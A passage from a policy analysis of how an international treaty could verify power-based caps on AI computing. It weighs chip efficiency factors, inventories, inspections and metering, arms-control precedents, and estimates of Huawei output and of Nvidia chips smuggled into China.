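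That remedy doesn't work for chip types. A low declared efficiency isn't suspicious in itself, because an honest operator in China may have only Ascend chips. But an operator with hidden Nvidia chips would declare the same low efficiency.

### What it would take to refute the other premises

Premise 2, that an acceptable cap must correct for the inequality, is a claim about what governments will accept, which depends partly on the cap's purpose. If the aim is to keep every site below a dangerous level of computing, drafters can calculate the megawatt limit from the most efficient chip on the market, leaving sites with less efficient chips with less computing. They would have to lower the limit as chips improved, but they wouldn't need to know which chips any particular site was using.

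Refuting premise 2 would require showing that countries with less efficient chips would sign such a treaty. China seems unlikely to sign, because an uncorrected cap would stop companies such as Huawei from using more power to make up for weaker chips, as Tom's Hardware reports they do now. The premise is much weaker for a national law, or for an agreement among countries that all buy the same hardware.

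A critic of premise 4 would have to find a way to learn the site's average performance per watt without identifying its chips. For instance, the site could run a known calculation while the verifier reads the power meter, and dividing the operations per second by the power would give the performance per watt. But the verifier needs to know the site's maximum efficiency, and this test establishes only a minimum. Under an adjusted cap the operator wants a low result, and can get one by slowing the efficient chips down or leaving some of them switched on but idle.

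Evidence of that kind could come from outside the facility, for example from records of which chips the country has made or bought. Such records would refute a stricter version of the premise, that the verifier has to identify the chips in each facility, but they don't fully refute the premise itself because they are still information about chips. Whether they are good enough depends on the treaty's tolerance, since allowing a 26% excess requires much less precise records than allowing 10%.

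The weak point of premise 5 is that an efficiency factor requires less information than an inventory. For the mixed site above, the factor requires only the 58% share, while a full inventory would list 20,000 chips, possibly with serial numbers. A critic could refute the premise by showing that a verifier can reliably establish the share with much less work than the whole list would take.

The two tasks also have different purposes. Scher and Thiergart describe two approaches to locating chips. In the simpler one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chip leaves. That matters when a treaty tracks every chip, because a missing one may be in a secret facility. Under an adjusted cap at a single site, removing an efficient chip is harmless because it only lowers the site's true capacity. The verifier has to watch for efficient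 chips being brought in. This may allow a lighter check, although inspectors would still need to get inside.

Premise 6, that power adds nothing once the inventory is known, rests on simple arithmetic. Each Blackwell chip in the example performs 2.5 PFLOPS and each Ascend chip 0.78, so the verifier can calculate the capacity of the 20,000 chips without a power meter, as 25 + 7.8 = 32.8 EFLOPS. Using power gives the same answer in more steps, because the power of each chip type cancels out. The verifier multiplies by it to find that type's share of the total power, then divides by it to find the performance per watt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents directly to a cluster's computing capacity or memory.

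The cancellation depends on the inventory being complete and the site having enough power to run every chip at its rated speed. A critic of premise 6 would have to show that one of these conditions often fails, and that a meter would help when it does. For example, if a site has chips that need 150 MW but a supply of only 100 MW, its computing is limited by the supply, and the inventory overstates how much it can do.

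Designers of verification schemes do not seem to consider power readings redundant. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, all five proposals that monitor power also include a registry of chip locations. But these proposals use the power data to find hidden sites, which is a different task from measuring the capacity of a declared one. Baker and colleagues come closer to contradicting premise 6. They suggest metering the electricity supplied to each server, even at declared sites, to record how many hours the chips are active. Those readings would measure the computing a site performs, however, so premise 6 could still be true for a treaty that limits only capacity.

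### Three conclusions of different strength

A critic of power caps could use these premises to defend a modest conclusion or a sweeping one. The modest conclusion is that an equal cap requires some information about chips. It rests on premises 1 to 3 and on a weak reading of premise 4, that every measurement must involve chips in some way. The information could come from a factory or a customs office, so inspectors wouldn't necessarily have to enter a data centre. Premise 2 is the most doubtful, because the parties don't need the correction if they accept unequal computing.

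A stronger conclusion is that the verifier needs access inside each facility. This requires the strict reading of premise 4 (only the chips in that building will do) and the part of premise 5 about access. The conclusion fails if outside records can set a tight enough upper limit on the average, or if the operator can prove its chip mix without letting anyone in.

The sweeping conclusion is that the verifier needs a full inventory, which makes the power cap redundant. It depends on all six premises, including premise 5, which claims that finding the chip mix takes as much effort as a complete inventory. A critic who wants to abandon power caps altogether has to defend this conclusion. An opponent can refute it by showing that a sample of racks is enough to estimate the mix, or that a meter can detect violations that an inventory misses. Neither result would show that the verifier can do its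 job without entering the facility.

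## What verifying a chip inventory involves and what power adds to it

Checking a chip inventory can mean anything from looking at a few racks to tracking every chip from the factory. An efficiency factor requires much less information than an inventory, so the assumption in premise 5 that it needs the demanding kind of check goes too far. Inspectors would probably still have to enter the building to get that information, though. Power readings can reveal omissions that inspectors couldn't find by reading the list, so the claim in premise 6 that a verifier with a complete inventory has no further use for them also goes too far.

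### Four levels of knowledge

A verifier can know a site's chips at four levels of detail, and the burden grows with each level. A type list gives the chip models present. Power shares give the fraction of the site's power that goes to each type. Chip counts give the number of chips of each type. A full registry records every chip's serial number and lets the verifier track each chip from the factory to its rack.

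The table applies all four to the mixed site from the previous section, which draws about 35 MW and has 10,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems.

| What the verifier has | Entry for the mixed site | Capacity the verifier can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Type list | GB200 and CloudMatrix 384 | between 19 and 43 EFLOPS |
| Power shares | GB200 racks use 58% of 35 MW | 33 EFLOPS |
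| Chip counts | 10,000 of each | 33 EFLOPS |
| Full registry | 20,000 serial numbers, with locations and histories | 33 EFLOPS |

Knowing only which two chip types are in use leaves the computing capacity uncertain by a factor of 2.3, because either type might be using nearly all the power. Knowing each type's share of the power removes that uncertainty, and so does counting the chips. Serial numbers don't change the capacity estimate and matter only for a treaty that tracks individual chips.

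At a site with one type of chip, the type list is enough, since that type's share is 100%. At a mixed site, the operator could keep each type in its own hall with a separate meter. In the example, one meter would read about 20 MW and the other about 15 MW, so the verifier could calculate the shares without counting chips. Someone would still have to go in and inspect the racks, or a sample of them, to confirm that the second hall holds only Ascend chips. Separate metering would therefore reduce labour and record-keeping more than it would reduce the need for access.

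Baker and colleagues take a similar view of a more ambitious agreement, one that sets rules for how developers train and deploy AI models. They think operators would have to declare their large clusters, but that declaring individual chips is helpful rather than strictly necessary. If that is right, a treaty that needs only an efficiency factor can surely do without serial numbers.

Every row of the table assumes that the verifier has the correct rating for each chip type. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip maker might collude with the operator, especially if both are from the same country. If Huawei managed to understate the 910C's speed by 10%, every CloudMatrix site could draw 11% more power than it should. The verifier could compare the chips with others whose performance it knows or, for more precision, strip a chip layer by layer and scan its circuits. This is also intrusive, but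 it is needed only once for each chip type and can be done away from a data centre.

### Declaring and counting

The treaty has to define "AI chip" before anyone can count them. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which looks at a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres. The US government has already had to revise these criteria once. Future methods might also let operators pool gaming chips, which the definition mostly leaves out.

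An adjusted cap is less sensitive to this problem than a limit on chip numbers. A meter records the power used by all the machines in the building, including those whose chips fall outside the treaty's definition of an AI chip. The drafters would only have to choose a factor for the machines outside the definition, and could set it high to be safe.

In Scher and Thiergart's procedure, each country first declares where its AI data centres are and identifies and counts the chips in them. It then updates this registry when chips move or change owners. Operators do this work, so the verifier needs no access at this stage. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible and expect it to take less than a year to develop. But they expect a difficult start, because millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024 and they knew of no central record of them.

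Inspectors then visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the chips is at the locations listed in the registry. Scher and Thiergart also rate this step highly feasible within a year, but call the access it needs politically difficult. Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors on site could compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing capacity, confirm that it uses only approved chip models and look for signs of tampering.

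Confirming that chips are approved models requires only a list of types, while adding up their capacity requires counts and comparing identifiers requires a registry. A treaty that needed only an efficiency factor could drop the comparison of identifiers or keep it for a narrower purpose. For example, numbering the racks would stop an operator from showing inspectors the same Ascend racks in two halls.

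New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is a precedent for visits that mainly consist of counting. It provided for 18 inspections a year, with set procedures for counting particular weapons. Wasil and colleagues think the expertise for data-centre inspections exists and that the missing part is agreement on standards. They also note that inspections take time and specialists and need the host's consent, and that seeking consent may give an operator time to hide a violation. Challenge inspections at short notice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, would shorten that time.

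### Keeping the count valid

A chip count is only certain to be right on the day of the visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material so that inspectors can tell on the next visit whether anyone has opened them. Wasil and colleagues consider these seals the most significant precedent for the detailed inspection of hardware.

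Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and guarded entrances. Cameras pointed at the chips would let inspectors see whether anyone removes, adds or swaps one. The inspectors would probably install their own cameras. Chips could enter or leave only through doors that both sides watch. Most data centres already have fences and cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. They rate the arrangement as highly feasible within two years.

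Baker and colleagues have less confidence in cameras, which they group with other supporting measures that are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to get around. The same group includes another IAEA practice, inspecting a building during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

The disagreement matters less for an adjusted cap than for a chip registry, because the cameras only have to detect efficient chips entering the site in large numbers. With a 10% tolerance, a 100 MW site that claims to run only CloudMatrix systems would need about 3,800 hidden Blackwell chips to exceed the limit. Those chips would fill 53 GB200 racks, and inspectors would have grounds for a search if they noticed just one rack being brought in.

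Scher and colleagues ask for much more access. Their draft agreement would require continuing physical access to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. They ask for this much access because they want to know what the chips are doing, particularly whether they are training new models, but an efficiency factor doesn't depend on what the chips are doing.

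### Following chips from the factory

A registry that begins with declared data centres misses any chip that never reached one. Most designers of verification schemes therefore want to start at the factory. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, though only three include inspections of chip factories.

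Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips. Companies along the supply chain would document every transfer, and inspectors would visit the factories to check their capacity and output. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Baker and colleagues propose following only a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, and possibly exempting owners of small quantities. These methods all require access to factories, where companies guard their trade secrets, but little or no access to data centres.

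Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking production is technically sufficient today because so few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could stop production of new chips at these companies.

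This works well for Nvidia, which relies on TSMC for its processors and on the three memory makers. A verifier could compare records from several companies, most of them held in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. But Huawei now depends on Chinese factories for the processors in its newer Ascend chips, so TSMC's records would not show how many Ascend 950s exist. Foreign memory makers' records could still set an indirect upper limit on that number as long as Huawei needed their memory, but old stockpiles would loosen the limit and Chinese-made memory would remove it.

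Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as one way to evade customs checks. They propose inspecting the factories and comparing their output with the country's declarations, which in this case requires China's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime with a harsher fallback, under which any factory that can't be tracked must stop production. For Ascend chips, that could mean asking China to shut down much of its AI chip industry, which China seems unlikely to accept.

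The gap would badly weaken a treaty that limited the number of chips. It matters less for an adjusted cap, because the chips that escape tracking are the less efficient ones. If a declared CloudMatrix site has more Ascend chips than the verifier knows about, the metered cap still limits their combined power use. Hidden Nvidia chips would make the efficiency factor wrong. Production tracking covers those chips best, but if it starts now it would miss the ones already in China, some of which were smuggled. The adjusted cap would also lose its advantage if Chinese factories began to make chips as efficient as Nvidia's.

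### Registries and location checks in 2026

Epoch AI's private estimate was the nearest thing to a world chip inventory that Koopmanschap and Barten could use in 2026. It attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A verifier using these figures would know roughly how many of these chips China had, but not which companies owned them.

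Chips might one day report their own location. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a signal to the chip and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance, and replies to several servers narrow down the area. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. If someone extracts the key, a chip in another location can answer in its place.

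Nvidia's H100 already has a private key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would withstand a determined state. In November 2024, they estimated that location checks of this kind would take two to four years to develop, which means late 2026 at the earliest. Koopmanschap and Barten still discuss on-chip checks as proposals. A faster option is to put existing chips in tamper-proof boxes, each with a small secure processor that handles the location check. The boxes would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install, and fitting them would require temporary access to the chips.

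Even a secure version would be of limited use for an efficiency factor. The method gives only a general location, which may not be enough to tell one data centre from another. It also works only for chips that respond. A verifier could treat a missing response as a warning if it had a complete list of the chips that should respond, but compiling that list requires production tracking.

### Looking for undeclared sites

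The last step is to look for chips that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart, who prefer to track chips, think this might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could hide a site underground or underwater, although building it would involve more people who might talk.

This search is expensive, but an efficiency correction doesn't add to the cost. A secret 50 MW data centre would violate a plain megawatt cap, an adjusted cap or a limit on chip numbers, so the verifier would have to look for it under any of them. One advantage of a registry is that it can show how many chips are missing, which a meter at a declared site can't. If factories have shipped 100,000 chips to a country and inspectors can find only 90,000, they know that 10,000 are missing.

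Premise 5 is therefore wrong about the effort required. A factor for a declared site requires neither serial numbers nor a record of each chip's movements. The premise is more accurate about access, since none of these procedures lets a verifier confirm the chip mix at a particular site unless someone goes inside.

### Checking the inventory against the meter

Premise 6 holds only if the inventory is complete. One way to check this is power accounting, in which the verifier calculates how much power the declared chips should draw and compares it with the meter reading.

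Suppose an operator declares 50,000 of Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) in GB200 NVL72 racks. They would fill about 694 racks, which should draw about 101 MW at 145 kW each. If the meter reads 115 MW, the operator has to explain the other 14 MW, which is enough for about 7,100 more GPUs in the same kind of rack. An inspector with only the declared list would have no reason to suspect that it left out any chips.

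The reading doesn't prove that the extra GPUs exist. The power might go to cooling, storage, or about 9,800 undeclared Ascend chips in CloudMatrix systems, which would add about 8 EFLOPS rather than the 18 EFLOPS of the extra GPUs. But the discrepancy gives inspectors a reason to visit, and a meter can reveal it within hours of the chips being switched on, while the next routine inspection may be months away.

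The precision of power monitoring depends partly on where the meters are. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Measuring individual chips would be more accurate, but might require altering the servers to fit a sensor between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. One meter per rack is a compromise. Inspectors may also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They can roughly check the readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

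Uncertainty about the expected draw is probably the larger problem. The 145 kW figure is close to a rack's maximum, while Meta sets aside only about 98 kW for 72 chips of the same type. If the declared racks drew 98 kW each, the operator could add almost 24,000 undeclared GPUs before the reading passed 101 MW. The verifier would therefore have to estimate the expected draw from measurements of working racks.

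An operator could also slow the declared chips whenever undeclared ones were running, so that total power use never looked suspicious. This would be a serious violation of a limit on chip numbers, and the power meter would not detect it. The operator gains much less under a power cap, provided the hidden chips are of the declared type, because any power they use is unavailable to the declared chips. The site's computing then rises only as much as running more chips at lower power improves their efficiency.

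Power accounting is much weaker against substitution. A site with 179 CloudMatrix systems and one with 690 GB200 racks both draw 100 MW, so a verifier could not tell from the total if an operator declared the first and installed the second. Meters on individual racks would work better. A CloudMatrix system's 16 racks average 35 kW each, so a reading of 145 kW would be hard to explain. But a careful operator could avoid such readings by spreading the Nvidia chips over more racks, so the verifier would still need to look inside some racks.

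Even a complete inventory does not show the chips' operating point, but a verifier can estimate it by dividing the site's metered power by the chip count. Meta's planning figures for a 150 MW site give 2.03 kW per chip for 74,000 GB200 chips at full power and 1.74 kW per chip for 86,000 at the lower setting. This method works only when the site is busy.

The meter also shows which chips are switched off. An inventory counts a spare chip in a crate the same as one that runs all day. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip without power cannot contribute to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten would switch off any hardware whose use the verifier cannot check, then monitor it to make sure it stays off. A meter on the circuit is a simple way to monitor it.

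### Limits on use

Premise 6 fails more clearly for treaties that limit use (the computing a site performs) instead of capacity. A complete inventory shows how fast the chips could work, but not whether they were running at any given time.

One way to check use is to count chip-hours, where one chip running for an hour is one chip-hour. In the method that Baker and colleagues describe, meters on each server show how long its chips were active. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

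chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues call 50% utilisation common for training, meaning that the work achieves half of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, the run would take about 560,000 chip-hours. The 10,000 chips provide 1.68 million chip-hours in a week, so the remaining 1.12 million would be enough for two more runs of the same size.

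This calculation depends on the chip type. If the chips were really B200s, which are 2.3 times as fast, they could complete almost seven such runs in the same week instead of three. It also depends on the assumed utilisation, which the verifier has to set high because a low estimate would let a skilled operator hide work. An honest operator who achieved only 30% would need about 930,000 chip-hours for the run and could account for only 560,000 of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators improve, which would in effect give them technology.

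Baker and colleagues also estimate the operations from the power itself, as an integral over the period in question:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power the chips draw at time t, and e(t) is their performance per watt at that moment. Since a watt is one joule per second, performance per watt is the same as operations per joule.

A verifier that doesn't know the chip type cannot choose a starting value for e(t). A site that draws 100 MW for a day can perform at most 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations in a 16-bit format on GB200 racks, but only about 4.7 × 10²⁴ on CloudMatrix systems. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.3, which is the efficiency ratio k.

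Knowing the chip type doesn't determine e(t) either, because e(t) also varies with the workload and operating conditions. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, during which throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A larger complication is that chips often repeat calculations during training because that can be faster than fetching stored results from memory. The power reading reflects these repeats, but the declared total may leave them out. The verifier could forbid or limit the repetition, but that would make training less efficient.

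Scher and Thiergart propose avoiding the formula by recording the pattern of power draw that permitted work produces. An inspector reviews an operator's code while measuring the chips' power draw, and afterwards only has to watch for departures from that pattern. This requires access to the code at least once, which operators may resist more strongly than a count of their chips. Baker and colleagues also worry that an operator could do the permitted work in fewer chip-hours without changing the pattern, and use the time saved for something else.

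These uncertainties help explain the weak limit Kimpson and colleagues found in their measurements on Nvidia A100s. An adjusted cap avoids much of this difficulty because it limits what a site could do at its rated speed. A site held to 54 EFLOPS cannot perform more than about 4.7 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in a day, whatever its operator runs. The verifier has to identify the chip mix correctly but doesn't need to know what the chips were doing.

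## Fixed and fleet-average efficiency factors

Premise 2 is that an acceptable cap must correct for differences in efficiency. The argument also depends on the assumption that this correction must be based on the chips in each building. Treaty drafters have at least three ways to correct for efficiency without checking the chips in any building. They can negotiate a different megawatt limit for each country once, treat every watt as if it powered the most efficient chip available, or give each country one average efficiency factor calculated from production, import and sales records.

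Suppose two countries each agree to limit their AI computing capacity to 1,240 EFLOPS. Country A, which runs only GB200 racks, would reach the limit at 1,000 MW, while Country B, which runs only CloudMatrix systems, would reach it at about 2,310 MW.

### Unequal caps fixed by negotiation

The simplest treaty includes those two megawatt figures in its text. Both sides must accept the figures, but they don't have to be exactly right. After the treaty is signed, the verifier measures only power.

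If the negotiators misjudge the efficiency ratio k, one side gets too much computing capacity. Suppose they set k at 3.5, which the ratings of Huawei's newer Atlas 950 cabinets could support, but B uses CloudMatrix systems with a k of 2.3. B is then allowed to draw 3,500 MW, which gives it about 1,880 EFLOPS, 51% over the intended limit. An estimate that is too low favours A.

Even a correct ratio goes out of date, because each country's cap is a plain megawatt cap once the treaty is in force. The side whose hardware improves faster gains, and that would probably be A. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and the gap between their best chips to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times by next year. These multiples are per chip, so the gap per watt will be smaller. But B would gain if its operators obtained Nvidia hardware. If GB200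 racks used a fifth of its 2,310 MW, B would exceed the intended limit by 26%.

The verifier therefore needs some evidence about national chip stocks to know when the ratio is out of date, though it doesn't need to know which chips are in any one building. An expiry date would force the parties to revisit the ratio. Without one, whichever side had gained from the outdated ratio could refuse to reopen the treaty.

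### A worst-case factor

Under a worst-case factor, both countries get a cap of 1,000 MW because the verifier assumes that all power feeds GB200 racks. Neither country can gain by lying about its chips. However, this puts B at a disadvantage, since its CloudMatrix systems supply only 537 EFLOPS at 1,000 MW, or 43% of the treaty's intended limit.

Owners of older Nvidia chips would also be worse off. If Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt held for the arithmetic the treaty measures, Rubin's release would cut both allowances from 1,000 MW to 185 MW, even for operators who owned no Rubin chips. Country A would have to switch off or replace four-fifths of its GB200 racks. Drafters could soften this by updating the factor only once a new chip made up a certain share of world supply, but until then its buyers would have more computing than the treaty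 counted.

The verifier still has to know which chip is the best, and that chip may not be for sale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, almost 4 million of them in TPUs, the chips it designs itself. The verifier would also have to check the ratings of such in-house chips and of any chips a government had developed in secret.

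### How SALT II and START I counted warheads

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles that carry several warheads, because satellite photographs show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. Under SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, if a country had tested a type of missile with multiple independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. The treaty also recorded the largest number of warheads that either side had tested on each existing type, and barred them from exceeding it. It limited the number of launchers but not the total number of warheads.

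In one case, SALT II in effect used a worst-case factor. The Soviet Union had silos for single-warhead missiles near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk that closely resembled its silos for multiple-warhead missiles. The parties agreed to count all the launchers in both areas under the multiple-warhead limits.

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. An attached memorandum assigned each missile type a number of warheads, such as three for the American Minuteman III and ten for the Soviet SS-18. Each deployed missile counted as that many warheads, whatever it actually carried. For bombers, the negotiators accepted numbers they knew were too low, because they were more worried about missiles, which can strike within half an hour. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. Most American bombers with such missiles counted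 as ten, although the treaty let them carry twenty.

These rules worked because launchers were large, missile types were few, and each type stayed in service for years. A country that wanted to put more warheads on a missile would normally have had to flight-test it, and the other side could watch the test and record the missile's radio signals. START I largely banned encrypting those signals. It also let inspectors examine a few missiles each year to confirm that they carried no more than their assigned number of warheads.

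A chip type corresponds most closely to a missile type, and its operating point to the missile's warhead load. The START I precedent therefore supports giving each chip type an agreed rating, regardless of how the operator runs it. But START I required both sides to know how many missiles of each type the other had. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which chips are inside, and an operator can replace them without a visible test. Nvidia also releases new hardware far more often than either country introduced new missiles, so the list of ratings would need constant additions.

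### What a national average gets right and wrong

A national average tries to supply the missing information from records kept outside the data centres. Suppose that 20% of country B's AI power feeds GB200 racks and 80% feeds CloudMatrix systems. Its average is

0.2 × 1.24 + 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.68 PFLOPS per kW

B may then draw about 1,830 MW, which gives it the intended 1,240 EFLOPS. The fleet average is correct for the country as a whole even if the verifier does not know where the GB200 racks are.

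A fleet-average factor is wrong for nearly every building. A site that runs only GB200 racks has 83% more capacity than the average implies, and a site that runs only Ascend chips has 21% less. Suppose the treaty also limited each site to 54 EFLOPS. At the average factor, every site could draw 80 MW. The GB200 sites would then have 99 EFLOPS and the Ascend sites 43, even if every declaration were true. Developers are likely to separate the chips by site anyway, since many in China save their Nvidia chips for training. The sites with the most unrecorded capacity would then be the ones training new models, which are the main concern of most treaty drafts.

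The average also becomes outdated as the chip mix changes. If the GB200 share rises from 20% to 40%, national capacity per megawatt rises by 21%, and B has about 1,500 EFLOPS until someone updates the factor. The update would cut B's allowance by 17%, to about 1,520 MW, so its government has a reason to report new chips late. Individual operators have even less reason to limit upgrades. An operator who replaces Ascend chips with GB200 racks more than doubles the site's computing, while the resulting allowance cut is spread over the whole country.

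Moving the share by 20 percentage points would take about 180,000 Blackwell chips in a country with 1,830 MW of AI load. A verifier would almost certainly notice that many legal imports but could miss smuggled ones. When the share is near 20%, each percentage point of error in it changes the fleet average by about 1%, so a treaty with a 10% tolerance requires the verifier to know the share to within 10 points.

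### Estimates of Huawei's output

China is the hardest important case because it makes its own chips, imports others legally and receives smuggled ones. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, a US under secretary of commerce, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (reported in Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025; quoted in Swarajya).

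Epoch AI puts the 2025 figure at 800,000. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C, and call the 200,000 figure far too low. Each 910C needs two processor dies, and they point out that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in breach of US export controls. Kessler may have counted only chips with processors made in China, which would explain part of the gap, but a national average has to include all the chips, wherever their processors were made.

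*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses 400,000 as a middle case and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the firm's own article, by Patel and colleagues, gives 805,000 for that year. The article gives a range of 250,000 to 300,000 for the 910Cs that Huawei could make in 2026 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

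| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | none given |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates output from the supply of memory, which it considers the main bottleneck. It adds up four sources:

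- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories already make in volume. This number comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.
- 430,000 of the 910C, using what remained of a stockpile of foreign memory, together with memory smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 of the 950DT, using high-bandwidth memory from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC.
- 80,000 more of the 950DT, using memory smuggled in 2026.

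The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, but the parts are less certain. To estimate smuggled memory, Epoch AI attributed unusually high revenue at two Asian distributors to smuggling and divided the excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. It also takes its figures for CXMT's memory production from SemiAnalysis, so the two groups' forecasts are not fully independent.

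The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, a range Feith (2026) cites in testimony for the US Senate's banking committee. That is about 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents by the chips' 16-bit ratings, below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000.

An efficiency factor depends as much on the mix of chips as on their total number. On paper, the 950PR performs about a third fewer 16-bit operations per watt than the 910C, and the 1.18 million chips of these two types in Epoch AI's forecast average about 0.86 TFLOPS per watt. A verifier who knew the total but assumed every chip was a 910C would overestimate computing per megawatt by 26%, and the error would hurt China.

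### Nvidia chips in China

Sales records cover legal imports fairly well. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts legal purchases of foreign AI chips at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. By number, most of these chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within US limits on arithmetic speed. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic performance.

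Legal sales of a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, began in 2026. The US government started to consider licences for it case by case in January. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries reached mainland China in August. James understands that each buyer's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The treaty would have to specify whether chips in a Hong Kong warehouse count as being in China, and whether chips count before anyone switches them on.

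Smuggled chips are the largest gap in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each one handles, giving a median of about 700,000.

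The first approach depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate. ChinaTalk gives a lower total of 452,000, and raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors brought one case against people at Supermicro, a server maker.

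Trade statistics suggest that the volume is large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in published Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. These patterns don't show where the chips were, because Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. ChinaTalk estimates this rented computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents. A cap on power within China wouldn't cover it, so the host countries would have to accept caps too.

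### How far off China's average could be

These estimates allow a rough calculation of China's average at the end of 2025. The table combines ChinaTalk's chip counts with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. The calculation assumes that half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and nearly all the other smuggled chips were H100s, which is close to Epoch AI's own mix.

| Chips in mainland China | Number | Rated chip power (MW) | 16-bit capacity (EFLOPS) |
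|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 128 | 99 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 81 | 115 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 598 | 221 |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 240 | 226 |
| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 455 | 489 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 450,000 | 350 | 600 |
| Total | 3,630,000 | 1,852 | 1,750 |

The average is 1,750 ÷ 1,852, or about 0.95 TFLOPS per watt. This counts only the chips' own power, so it is higher than whole-system figures. It also leaves out chips from AMD and smaller Chinese makers, which add roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is close to the total here, though the commenter doesn't give the number format.

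Changing one assumption at a time shows which uncertainties matter:

| Change | Average (TFLOPS per watt) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
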